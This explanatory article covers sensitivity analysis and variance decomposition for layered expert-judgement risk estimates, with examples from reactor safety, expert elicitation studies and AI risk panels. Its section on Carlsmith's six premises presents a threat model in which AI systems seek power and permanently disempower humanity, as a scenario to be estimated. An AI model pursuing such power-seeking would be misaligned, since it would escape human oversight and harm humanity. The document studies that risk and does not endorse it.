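# Sensitivity analysis and variance decomposition for expert-judgement estimates of catastrophic risk

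## Risk estimates built from chains of expert judgements

A layered estimate is a probability computed from several other probabilities, most of them judged rather than measured. Each input is usually the probability of a step, which is one event on the way to an outcome. The estimator multiplies the probabilities of the steps along each complete route to the outcome, called a branch, and then adds up the branches. Engineers estimate the risk of reactor accidents this way, and catastrophe researchers have applied the method to nuclear war, laboratory-made pandemics and artificial intelligence (AI). Experts are unsure of the inputs, so the result is uncertain too. Sensitivity analysis examines how much the result changes when the inputs change. Variance decomposition, one form of sensitivity analysis, divides the spread of the result into shares and assigns them to inputs.

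### Why counting fails

Past counts are enough to estimate deaths from car crashes, so no layered estimate is needed. Americans had about 15 million road accidents in 1971 and roughly one in 300 was fatal, which makes some 50,000 deaths, and unless roads or cars change a good deal, the next year's count will be similar. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), known as WASH-1400, includes this calculation, but its subject was a much rarer event, the melting of a reactor core. Reactors of the relevant type had by then run commercially for some 200 reactor-years without a melt, which is weak evidence of how rare melts are. If cores melted once in every 1,000 reactor-years on average, 200 reactor-years would still pass without a melt about four times in five.

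The likelihood of a catastrophe that would end humanity is even harder to estimate from history. Beard, Rowe and Fox point out in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (2020) that there is only one history to look at, and that people can look at it only if the catastrophe has not happened. This selection effect is known as the "anthropic shadow".

The NRC got around the problem by breaking the rare event into more common ones. Probably nobody has seen a fair coin land heads fifty times in a row, but anyone can calculate the chance. Each toss has a probability of one half of landing heads, so the chance of fifty heads in a row is 0.5^50, or about one in a million billion.

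Coin tosses are independent, which means that the result of one gives no information about the next. Most steps in an accident are not like that, and the estimator then needs conditional probabilities. The conditional probability of B given A, in symbols P(B | A), is the probability that B happens in those cases where A has happened. The backup generators of a power station might fail once in 1,000 trials on an ordinary day and once in ten after an earthquake has cut the mains. If the chain starts with the earthquake, the second number belongs in it. For three steps the rule is:

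P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

This identity always holds. The doubts concern the numbers that go into it, and whether the steps are the right ones.

Beard and colleagues describe both a frequentist and a Bayesian account of probability. On the frequentist account, a probability reflects how often something has happened in past observations. On the Bayesian account, it is a credence, one person's degree of belief, which that person should revise as evidence comes in. The car-crash figures fit the frequentist account well, but for most steps towards an unprecedented catastrophe, only the Bayesian account is available.

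### Event trees and fault trees

Thomas Wellock, the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), writes in the agency's short history *The Reactor Safety Study* that NASA and aircraft manufacturers had developed fault-tree tools suitable for reactors by 1971. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed to calculate the probabilities of innumerable chains of component failure and combine them. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, was persuaded but troubled, and wondered whether they dared undertake it. The Atomic Energy Commission sponsored the work before the NRC took it over.

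An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event, such as a large break in a cooling pipe, and splits in two at each system that could affect what follows: station power, emergency core cooling, the equipment that removes radioactivity, and the containment. Each system works or fails, so four systems give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 sequences. Analysts can rule out many of these from knowledge of the plant. For example, none of the other systems can run if station power fails, which cuts the number of sequences by about half. The probability of any remaining sequence is the probability of the pipe break times the conditional probability of each success or failure along the way.

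A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. One of the NRC examples is the loss of electric power to the safety systems. These systems need both alternating and direct current, so losing either is enough to cause the failure. Engineers join two such causes with an OR gate, which adds their probabilities when these are small. If each supply fails with probability 0.001, power fails with a probability of about 0.002. Alternating current can come from the grid or from the station's own diesel generators, so it fails only if both do. Engineers join these causes with an AND gate, which multiplies their probabilities. They continue down the tree until they reach failures for which records exist, such as those of a pump or a valve.

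Multiplying the probabilities of two failures at an AND gate is correct only if the failures are independent, and Rasmussen's team spent much of its effort on ways they might not be. One operator can make the same mistake on two pumps, or both pumps can have the same manufacturing defect. The team called this common mode failure. In the simplest cases, where one system's failure disables the others, a single probability replaces the product of several, and the calculated probability of the accident is much higher.

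The team treated the failure rates as generally uncertain by a factor of 10 or 100. Reactors had had too few failures to estimate the rates from, so most of the records came from industry at large, including fossil-fuelled power stations and chemical plants. To find out how much this uncertainty mattered, the team used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws every input at random from its distribution and calculates the result. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the answer is. The team estimated the probability of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

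A review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method of WASH-1400 but called some of the calculations "indefensible", and it objected that the executive summary ignored the uncertainty in the probabilities. The NRC disowned the summary. Two months later, in 1979, the accident at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor. It involved a small loss of coolant and operator error, both of which WASH-1400 had ranked as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown. NRC interest in the method slowly revived. The match between the accident and the ranking is decent evidence that such trees can find the weak points of a plant, but it is hardly evidence for the figure of one in 20,000.

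### From failure records to opinions

The method works best when people have counted how often the events at the bottom of the tree occur. Rasmussen's team could not fully cover sabotage because it found no convincing way to estimate the probability that someone would attack a plant.

Estimates of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent disaster, contain many such steps. Martin Hellman split a nuclear war arising from a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis into a sequence of four events. Several researchers split a pandemic that starts from influenza research into an infection in the laboratory and a failure of biosecurity. Two of these pandemic estimates differ by a factor of more than ten million, although Beard and colleagues note that both came from the same simple model, so agreeing on the steps evidently does little to make the estimates agree.

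In their review, 45% of the 66 sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. More recently, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, proposed adapting event trees, fault trees and Monte Carlo simulation to advanced AI. Many of the numbers these methods need would have to come from elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts.

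### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a prominent layered estimate of AI risk. He examined a single branch, in which AI systems outside human control take power from humanity by 2070, divided it into six premises, and gave each a credence conditional on the ones before it.

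| Premise | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which confer power, that make and execute plans, and that understand what power over humans would do for those plans | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
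| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, with high impact (say, more than $1 trillion of damage) | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's credences rest on very different kinds of judgement, although they look uniform in the column. For the first premise, he drew on investigations by colleagues and on expert opinion about the pace of AI progress. For the fourth, he weighed the warnings that smaller failures would give, and companies' strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes, against the number of less careful actors. He had not thought very much about the sixth premise.

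He asked readers not to put much weight on the numbers. When he entered low-end values for the premises, the product fell to about 1%, and with high-end values it rose to about 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. He also worried about the format, because people may find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have already come true, and because a longer list of premises tends to produce a smaller product, since people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. As a check, he recast the argument in three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again arrived at about 5%, though he did not think this was strong confirmation because he was already used to the six-premise version.

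In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. He did not update the report's six credences, so a reader cannot tell from it which judgements had changed. The product would double if his credence in the third premise rose from 40% to 80%, or if his credences in the third and fifth both rose from 40% to about 57%. Reviewers of the report gave quite different probabilities for the same premises. Both of Carlsmith's totals are out of date as forecasts because they predate ChatGPT.

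### A three-step example

Six premises without published ranges are hard to calculate with, so this section uses an invented catastrophe with a single branch and three steps, A, B and C. An expert thinks the probability of A is either 0.4 or 0.8, the probability of B given A is either 0.1 or 0.5, and the probability of C given both is either 0.02 or 0.38. The two values of each input are equally likely. The inputs are also independent, so learning that A's probability was 0.8 would not change her mind about B's or C's.

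The expert's doubt about whether the probability of C is 0.02 or 0.38 is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which research might reduce. Even if research settled on 0.38, whether C happens would still be uncertain. This remainder is aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance in the process itself. The expert's even split between the two values is a second-order distribution, a probability distribution over the value of a probability.

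The inputs combine in eight ways, each with a probability of one eighth:

| A | B | C | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0008 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0016 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0040 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0080 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.0152 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.0304 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.0760 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.1520 |

The mean weights each value by its probability. The eight products add up to 0.288, so their mean is 0.288 / 8 = 0.036. Because the inputs are independent, multiplying their means gives the same result: 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036. The expert should give this number if asked for a single probability of the catastrophe. The median lies midway between the two middle products, 0.0080 and 0.0152, at about 0.012, or a third of the mean. Six of the eight products are smaller than the mean, and the largest makes up more than half of the total.

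Variance measures spread as the mean of the squared distances from the mean. Both values of A are 0.2 from its mean of 0.6, so A has a variance of 0.2² = 0.04. The variance of the product is about 0.00247. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.05, which is larger than the product's mean.

Monte Carlo simulation would give nearly the same answers without the table. In each round, three coin tosses choose the values of A, B and C, and their product is recorded. After 8,000 rounds, each of the eight products will have turned up about 1,000 times. Simulation is unnecessary for an example this small, but it is useful when six inputs can each take any value within a range, because it is impossible to list every combination.

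The expert's estimate is now 0.036, with a range from 0.0008 to 0.152, a factor of 190. Before she pays for research into one of the steps, she wants to know where that spread comes from. The high and low values differ by 0.4 for A and B and by 0.36 for C. But from low to high, A only doubles, while B grows fivefold and C nineteenfold. This leaves open which input is responsible for the spread, and what it means to say so.

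## Eliciting probabilities and ranges from experts

Every method for tracing the spread of an estimate starts from the ranges that experts give for the inputs. If the expert in the three-step example had put the probability of C at either 0.15 or 0.25, C would have looked like a minor source of uncertainty, and no later calculation could have shown that her range was too narrow. Obtaining the ranges carefully therefore matters at least as much as analysing them.

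For each step, the analyst needs a best estimate of its probability, given that the earlier steps have happened, and a range around that estimate. The analyst also needs to know whether the expert would change her estimate for one step if she learned that another was more likely than she had thought. Most studies collect the estimates and ranges but no information about this dependence.

### From a range to a distribution

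The three-step example used two-valued beliefs to keep the arithmetic simple, but few experts think that way. Suppose an expert gives a step a lowest probability of 0.05, a highest of 0.4 and a best guess of 0.2, and is 80% confident that the true value lies within that range. Monte Carlo simulation draws values from a complete distribution, so the analyst has to fit one to her four numbers.

The usual choice is a beta distribution. Its height at x is proportional to x^(a−1) × (1−x)^(b−1), where a and b set the shape. Its mean is a / (a + b) and, if a and b are both greater than 1, it peaks at (a − 1) / (a + b − 2). *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses it because it can be heavily skewed in either direction and always stays between 0 and 1.

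The expert has not said how the remaining 20% divides between the two sides of her range. If half of it lies on each side, 0.05 is her 10th percentile and 0.4 is her 90th, and a beta distribution with a = 1.6 and b = 6.2 fits both almost exactly. Its mean is 0.205, which looks like a good match for her best guess. But the curve peaks at 0.10. If by "best guess" she meant the single most likely value, the peak should be at 0.2, and a different beta distribution achieves that while keeping 80% of the probability inside her range:

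| Reading of her answers | a | b | Below 0.05 | Above 0.4 | Peak | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ends of the range are the 10th and 90th percentiles | 1.6 | 6.2 | 10% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.205 |
| The best guess is the most likely value | 2.4 | 6.6 | 2% | 18% | 0.20 | 0.267 |

Both curves are defensible. If the expert gave these same answers for three steps in a row, the product of the means would be 0.009 with one curve and 0.019 with the other, so a convention the expert may never have heard of would more than double the estimate.

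Methods differ in how they treat an expert's central estimate. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (Wilson, Farrow and colleagues, 2023) describes a standard approach in which experts give three percentiles, usually including the median, and the analyst fits a curve as closely as possible to all three. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) treats the best guess as the most likely value, because earlier research suggests that experts tend to report that value. The simplest way to resolve the ambiguity is to draw the curve, show it to the expert, and ask whether she thinks there is, for example, an 18% chance that the value exceeds 0.4.

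Ranges given at different confidence levels must be converted to a common level before they can be compared. One method stretches them in proportion. Suppose an expert gives a best guess of 0.2 and an 80% range of 0.05–0.40. To convert this to a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distances from the best guess to each end, 0.15 and 0.2, by 90/80, which widens the range to 0.03–0.43. This method is crude and can produce impossible probabilities. If the expert had been only 50% confident in the original range, the new lower end would have been −0.07. Fitting a beta distribution first avoids this problem.

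When a step can happen many times, such as "a ransomware attack gets past a small firm's defences", a range for its probability can describe uncertainty about the share of attacks that succeed. Wilson and colleagues argue that the expert should give a single probability for an event that can happen only once. Analysts of catastrophic risk often ask for a range anyway. That range may describe how much the expert thinks more information would change her estimate, but no later observation could fall inside or outside it.

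### Delphi, IDEA, SHELF and the classical model

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi technique in the 1950s. Experts answer separately and give their reasons. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their answers, usually over two or three rounds. Anonymity lets a junior specialist disagree with a famous one without repercussions. In the probabilistic version that Wilson and colleagues describe, each expert states three percentiles and the lowest and highest plausible values. After the last round, the analyst averages the distributions fitted to these values. Answers tend to converge between rounds, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, since some participants move towards the group only to avoid standing out.

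The IDEA protocol is a modified Delphi whose name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts first make private estimates. They then see one another's answers and argue about them with a facilitator, which often reveals that two people had read the question differently. Afterwards they make a second private estimate, and the analyst combines the results mathematically, so the group never has to agree. For each quantity, the expert answers four questions in turn:

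1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest?

The order of the questions matters because people who name a best guess first tend to stay close to it when they set the limits of their range. Letting experts choose their own confidence level also seems to produce less overconfidence than requiring a fixed level, such as 90%.

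In the Sheffield elicitation framework (SHELF), experts record individual judgements, then meet in a workshop where they must agree on one distribution for the group. This distribution represents what a rational impartial observer would think after listening to the discussion, so the experts don't have to adopt it as their personal belief. The result has a clearer meaning than an average, and experts can challenge bad arguments during the workshop. But Wilson and colleagues warn that vocal or senior participants can dominate, and that a workshop covering several quantities typically takes days.

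Unlike Delphi and SHELF, Roger Cooke's classical model tests how good the experts are. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) write that it treats experts as statistical hypotheses. Experts answer the questions of interest and also test questions from their own field, whose answers the analyst knows or soon will. The analyst scores each expert on the test questions and gives the better performers more weight. Analysts who use IDEA often use weights from the classical model for the final aggregation.

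Suppose two experts answer ten test questions, giving a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each. If an expert's percentiles are right, the true answer should fall below the 5th percentile 5% of the time, between the 5th and 50th 45% of the time, between the 50th and 95th 45% of the time, and above the 95th 5% of the time. For the first expert, the counts in these four intervals are 1, 4, 4 and 1. For the second, they are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten answers lie outside ranges that should contain 90% of them.

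To measure the mismatch, the analyst calculates the relative information, I = Σ s × ln(s / p), where p is the expected share in each interval and s is the actual share. This comes to 0.044 for the first expert and 0.75 for the second. Multiplying I by twice the number of questions gives 0.9 and 15. The analyst compares these figures with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom to find the probability that an expert with correct percentiles would do at least this badly by chance. Cooke calls this probability statistical accuracy. It is 0.83 for the first expert and 0.002 for the second.

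An expert could score well on accuracy by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also scores informativeness, which is higher when ranges are narrow. The weight is the product of the two scores, and experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight. If these two experts were equally informative, the first would get more than 400 times the weight of the second. Differences this large explain the finding by Wilson and colleagues that the classical model in many cases gives all the weight to a single expert.

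NUREG-1150, the NRC's 1990 study of severe accidents at five American nuclear power plants, was one of the first large applications of formal elicitation. Critics had attacked the loose use of expert opinion in a 1987 draft, so the NRC's contractors redid the elicitation. They assembled panels of specialists from national laboratories, universities and industry for questions that experiments and computer codes could not settle, such as how a containment building would respond to a melting core. The specialists received training in probability, studied and discussed the issues, then gave their distributions individually and wrote down their reasons. The analysts averaged the distributions with equal weights and ran them through the plant models by simulation. This process was much more transparent than the draft's, but the panels answered no test questions, so the study could not measure whose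 ranges were reliable.

### How accurate the ranges are

Researchers who have checked experts' ranges have usually found them too narrow. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, report on 33 applications of the classical model between 2006 and March 2015, involving 320 experts. Fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. They were answering questions about their own subjects in professionally run studies, so an informal survey is unlikely to do better.

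Groups usually make more accurate estimates than their individual members. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 76 people with varying knowledge of the Great Barrier Reef to eight groups. The participants predicted 14 quantities that monitoring programmes later measured, including turtle strandings, wind speed and the density of a coral-eating starfish. A group's pooled judgement almost always beat those of individuals, and both improved in a second round after discussion. An individual may occasionally outperform the group, but an analyst can rarely identify that person in advance, because earlier studies reviewed in the paper found that years of experience, self-ratings and peer recommendations failed in many fields to predict who judges well.

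Test questions are supposed to solve this problem. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined how well they do by comparing performance weights with equal weights in the same 33 studies. Performance weights did better in all but one, but that comparison is biased towards them because it uses the same questions to set the weights and to score the result. Colson and Cooke therefore calculated the weights from 80% of the test questions in a study and scored the combined distributions on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies on an index that multiplies accuracy by informativeness.

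This is good evidence that the weights reflect real differences between experts, but the gain came from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted combinations were less statistically accurate than the equally weighted ones, though considerably more informative. That may suit someone who wants a sharp forecast, but it is less attractive in a sensitivity analysis, where a range that is too narrow makes an input look unimportant. The choice of score also matters. Wilson and colleagues tested their own statistical model, which needs no test questions, on 45 studies from the database of Cooke's group at Delft. By a different measure, it beat both equal weights and the classical model.

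### Whether good scores carry over

All this evidence comes from questions whose answers are known. Colson and Cooke (2018) acknowledge that analysts turn to experts where other data do not exist, which is where accuracy is hard to measure. Accuracy is even harder to measure for catastrophes. Beard and colleagues argue that nobody can calibrate experts on unprecedented events, and that although one could test AI researchers on near-term milestones, there is no obvious way to find out how success at short-term prediction relates to success at long-term prediction. One discouraging hint comes from the Good Judgment Project, which identified "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting world events. Their advantage shrank significantly on questions more than 12 months ahead.

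The best argument for test questions is that they measure an expert's habit of setting ranges too narrow or too wide, as well as her knowledge. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 40% of the time probably also sets her ranges too narrow when the subject is a pandemic or a rogue AI system. An analyst who knows this can widen the expert's ranges or give them less weight, so a bad score is useful even if the test questions are only loosely related to the question of interest. A good score is less informative, because it may reflect years of feedback on similar quantities, and no expert has had feedback on the collapse of civilisation.

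Experts' accuracy on small probabilities is also hard to test. The classical model usually tests experts on measurable quantities such as flow rates, but the inputs to a layered estimate are mostly probabilities, which nobody observes directly. Suppose an expert gives a probability of 1% to each of 100 independent events whose true probability is 3%. The chance that at most one of them happens, making her look well calibrated, is still about one in five. Detecting even a threefold error reliably would take several hundred resolved questions, and most elicitations have about ten.

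Structured procedures are worth using in this field mainly because they remove errors such as ambiguous questions, deference and ranges given without thought. Using them does not justify assuming that experts' 80% ranges for unprecedented steps contain the truth 80% of the time.

### Two recent panels on AI risk

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, carried out one of the most detailed elicitations for a layered estimate of AI risk. Murray, Quarks and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in a two-round study with the IDEA protocol. The study broke a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, into ten factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the damage per successful attack, and the probabilities of the steps in an attack. The experts estimated each factor's value if attackers had an AI system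 able to solve test tasks up to a certain difficulty, for five levels of difficulty. Each of these 50 estimates consisted of four numbers, so every expert was asked for up to 200 numbers per round. To reduce the workload, SaferAI left out factors whose probability was already 85% or more without AI.

The experts varied a lot in how much they widened their ranges when their best guesses were far from the group mean. The correlation between each expert's distance from the mean and the width of the range ran from 0.08 to 0.8, averaging 0.38. One expert's estimate was a third of the baseline value SaferAI had supplied, and another gave the same answer for one factor at every level of AI capability. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of attackers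 has no such limit.

SaferAI also put the questions to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and always within 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower than the human ones, by up to 70%. Such differences compound when an analyst multiplies the estimates. If three factors are each 70% too low, their product is 97% too low. In the full ransomware model, the human estimates implied a much larger increase in risk from AI than the simulated ones did, in places by more than a factor of ten.

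The five simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did, as expected when one model plays every part. As the hypothetical AI became more capable, the human experts' distributions for total risk developed longer tails, because the experts were less sure what an AI more capable than any they had seen could do. The model's distributions did not. Nobody knows which set of estimates is closer to the truth, and newer models may behave differently, but artificially narrow ranges would be a serious problem for a sensitivity analysis. SaferAI needed thousands of estimates, so it relied on the language model for its other eight scenarios, including when it attributed the increase in risk to particular factors.

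*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study that was broader but less detailed. It used a three-round Delphi with 272 experts between September and November 2025, and 214 completed every round. Experts rated only the kinds of AI risk they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each of the 24 kinds. For each risk they rated, experts distributed 100 points over five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Putting 20 points on "catastrophic" meant giving that outcome a 20% probability.

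The experts' average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming companies and governments took no additional measures. AI systems with dangerous capabilities had the highest average, 21.5%, which the experts thought pragmatic mitigations would reduce to about 12%. The definition of "catastrophic" was broad, including more than a million deaths but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which would not come close to threatening humanity. Saeri and colleagues add that their panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, who may be more worried than other experts and who tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

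Spreading points over outcomes is easy to explain and ensures that each expert's probabilities add up to 100%, but it yields only one probability of catastrophe per expert, with no range around it. The study reports an interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities, which describes how much the panel's average might change with a different sample of similar experts. Using this interval as a simulation input would be a mistake, because individual experts disagreed sharply about how many points to give a catastrophe, and a larger panel would narrow the interval even if its members disagreed just as much.

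### Why few studies ask about dependence

An expert who estimates the probability of a late step must assume that all the earlier steps have happened. SaferAI simplified this by asking for the probability of each attack step given success at the step before. This simplification is exact only if an attacker cannot succeed at one step without having succeeded at all the earlier ones, or if the earlier ones make no further difference. The number of questions grows quickly when a step has several possible causes. Five causes, each present or absent, give 2^5 = 32 combinations, and the step may have a different probability in each.

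Dependence between the expert's uncertainties is harder to ask about. In the three-step example, the analyst would have to ask something like, "If you learned that the probability of A was really 0.8, what would you then say about the probability of B?" People sometimes learn that an event has happened, but they almost never learn the true probability of a one-off event, so the expert has little experience to draw on. The answer can still matter, because the mean of the product would rise from 0.036 to 0.044 if the probabilities of A and B were always high or low together.

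Asking about every pair of factors would also burden experts considerably. Ten factors form 45 pairs, which at five levels of AI capability would have meant 225 more questions for SaferAI's experts. Completing a single risk model could already take up to a month of part-time work. Murray, Barrett and colleagues considered copulas, functions that link several distributions without changing any of them individually, but decided against them for simplicity. They acknowledge that more attackers would probably try if attacks were more likely to succeed, and that their model leaves out this effect.

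Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely it was that at least one of their 24 risks would lead to catastrophe, and they warn readers against inferring a high figure, since the outcomes are probably correlated. The figure depends heavily on how correlated they are. If 18 risks each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9^18) with independent risks, but only 10% if all 18 described the same disaster.

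## Tornado plots and changing one input at a time

The most direct way to find out which input causes the spread is one-at-a-time analysis. The analyst sets every input to a baseline value, usually its mean or a best guess, and calculates the estimate. She then changes one input to its low value and then its high value, records both results, and returns it to its baseline before changing the next. A tornado plot shows the results as horizontal bars with the longest at the top, so the chart narrows downwards like a tornado.

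With all three inputs at their means, the estimate in the three-step example is 0.036. Lowering A to 0.4 reduces it to 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.024, and raising A to 0.8 increases it to 0.048. The same calculations for B and C complete the plot:

```
C    ================|================    0.0036 to 0.0684
B        ============|============        0.0120 to 0.0600
A              ======|======              0.0240 to 0.0480
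                   0.036
```

The length of a bar is the input's swing. C has a swing of 0.0648, B of 0.048 and A of 0.024.

### Reading the bars

C's bar shows that the estimate would lie between 0.0036 and 0.0684 if A and B had their mean probabilities. It doesn't show how likely either end is. Although it is the longest bar, four of the eight possible products, with a combined probability of one half, lie outside it. B and C are both low in the two smallest products (0.0008 and 0.0016) and both high in the two largest (0.076 and 0.152). The plot leaves out these cases because it changes only one input at a time.

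Adding the bars together does not give the effect of changing all three inputs at once. Moving the inputs separately to their low values reduces the estimate by 0.012, 0.024 and 0.0324. Subtracting the total, 0.0684, from the original estimate would give a probability of −0.032, but the estimate with all three low is 0.0008. Adding the three increases to the original estimate gives 0.104, but the estimate with all three high is 0.152. The discrepancies come from interaction, because the effect of changing one factor in a product depends on the values of the others.

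*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015), which uses tornado plots to look for weak points in safety arguments, mentions that the plots also do not show which input is easiest to improve. That input may well have a short bar.

### The choice of range and baseline

No rule fixes the low and high values. *A Primer on Spreadsheet Analytics* (2008) leaves them to managerial judgement, while other analysts use percentiles, often the 10th and 90th. In the three-step example, these percentiles are the expert's two values, so the plot stays the same. But suppose she gave the probability of C a 95% chance of being 0.16 and a 5% chance of being 0.96. Its mean would still be 0.2 and its variance would hardly change, but its 10th and 90th percentiles would both be 0.16, so C's bar would have no length. If the plot used the lowest and highest values, the bar would run from 0.029 to 0.173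 and be by far the longest. Percentile ranges can therefore hide an unlikely but very bad possibility, which is a serious defect in an analysis of catastrophic risk.

Some analysts shift every input by the same amount. Moving each probability 10 percentage points up and down gives swings of 0.012 for A, 0.024 for B and 0.036 for C. The order is the same as before, but the bars no longer reflect how unsure the expert is about each step. The shift is also impossible for inputs close to 0 or 1, such as Carlsmith's sixth premise, at 95%. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) describes a version that changes each input by a fraction of its own value, such as 10%. This version cannot rank the inputs of a single branch, because changing any factor by 10% changes the product by 10%, so all three bars would run from 0.0324 to 0.0396.

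The baseline matters as well, because an input's swing in a single branch is the width of its range multiplied by the baseline values of all the other inputs:

| Baseline | Swing of A | Swing of B | Swing of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at their means | 0.024 | 0.048 | 0.065 |
| All low | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.014 |
| All high | 0.076 | 0.122 | 0.144 |
| A and B low, C high | 0.015 | 0.061 | 0.014 |

In the last row, B has the longest bar and C the shortest. That row's baseline is plausible for someone whose best guess is that the first two steps are fairly unlikely but the third often follows once they have happened.

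### Swing and slope

A related measure is the slope, or partial derivative, which is the rate at which the estimate changes as one input changes. In a single branch, the slope for each input is the product of the other inputs. At the means, this is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for A, 0.12 for B and 0.18 for C. Multiplying each slope by the width of the input's range gives that input's swing.

The slope does not depend on how uncertain the input is. If research narrowed the probability of C to between 0.19 and 0.21, its slope would still be 0.18, the steepest of the three, but its swing would shrink to 0.0036, the smallest. The slope is the better guide for someone who wants to reduce the risk rather than the uncertainty, because it measures how much the estimate changes when the input changes. A safeguard that cut the probability of C by one percentage point would lower the estimate by 0.0018. However,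 each slope holds only at the baseline. C's slope is 0.04 if A and B are both low and 0.40 if both are high.

Each bar shows the estimate only at an input's low and high values, so it also hides any curve between them. Spider diagrams can reveal the curve by plotting the estimate at several values of each input. But Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, point out that these diagrams move every input by the same percentages, which is rarely realistic. A layered estimate seldom needs a spider diagram, because the estimate changes in a straight line when one input moves alone, as long as that input appears no more than once in each branch.

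### The geometric objection

The statistician Andrea Saltelli has campaigned against one-at-a-time analysis for years. In *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, Saltelli and Annoni (2010) gave a geometric argument against it that they hoped would settle the matter. With three inputs, the ranges can be pictured as the sides of a cube. The analysis starts at the centre and moves along one axis at a time, so it can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. All its points lie within the largest sphere that fits in the cube, and this sphere fills about half the cube's volume.

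The proportion falls quickly as the number of inputs grows. For an even number of inputs n, it is (π/4)^(n/2) / (n/2)!, or 79% for two inputs, 8% for six (the number of Carlsmith's premises) and 0.25% for ten. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) adds that even these figures overstate the coverage, because the analysis explores only a few lines through the sphere.

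The damage depends on the form of the model as well as on volume. If a model only adds its inputs, the effect of moving several together is the sum of their separate effects, and an analyst can work out every corner from those few lines. Saltelli and his colleagues accept that the method is adequate for linear models. A layered estimate multiplies its inputs, so the results at its corners can differ from that sum. In the three-step example, the expert considers only the corners possible, but the plot uses seven points, the baseline and two for each input, and none of them is a corner.

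The method is still popular. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that about a third changed one input at a time, although only 7% used a clearly linear model. In medicine, researchers often ran a full Monte Carlo simulation and then added a tornado plot, when they could have plotted the simulated results against each input. Kozlova and Yeomans reviewed 131 papers on valuing flexibility in investment projects. Two-thirds used one-at-a-time analysis, and only four used a global method, which varies all the inputs together and measures the importance of each, for example with first-order indices.

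Analysts change one input at a time partly out of habit, but the method also has advantages. If only one input has changed, any change in the result must come from that input, and a reader can check each bar with a pocket calculator. The method also needs only 21 calculations for ten inputs. Changing inputs in pairs would reveal some of the interactions between them, but each pair would need its own grid of results.

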